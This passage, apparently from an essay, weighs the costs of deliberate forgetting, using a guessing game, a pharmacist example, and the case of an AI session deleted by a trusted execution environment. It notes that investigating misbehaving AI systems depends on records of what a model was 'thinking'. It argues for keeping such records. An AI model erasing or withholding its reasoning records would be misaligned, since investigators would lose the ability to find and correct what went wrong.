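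Finally, ignorance leads to mistakes. In the guessing game, an ignorant defender can avoid them by declining, so it never risks losing 10. But the same fact may matter for other decisions. For example, a pharmacist who forgets a customer to protect the price of one drug also forgets which drugs would make that customer ill. The defender loses 1 if it is seen to look, so it should look anyway if knowing the state would prevent a loss of more than 1 elsewhere.

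Forgetting can also make other people's mistakes harder to correct. Lindsey reports that investigations of misbehaving AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If a trusted execution environment has deleted the session, investigators have nothing to read. An outside body could keep an encrypted record, but then everyone who relied on the AI's ignorance would have to trust that body never to give the record back to the AI.
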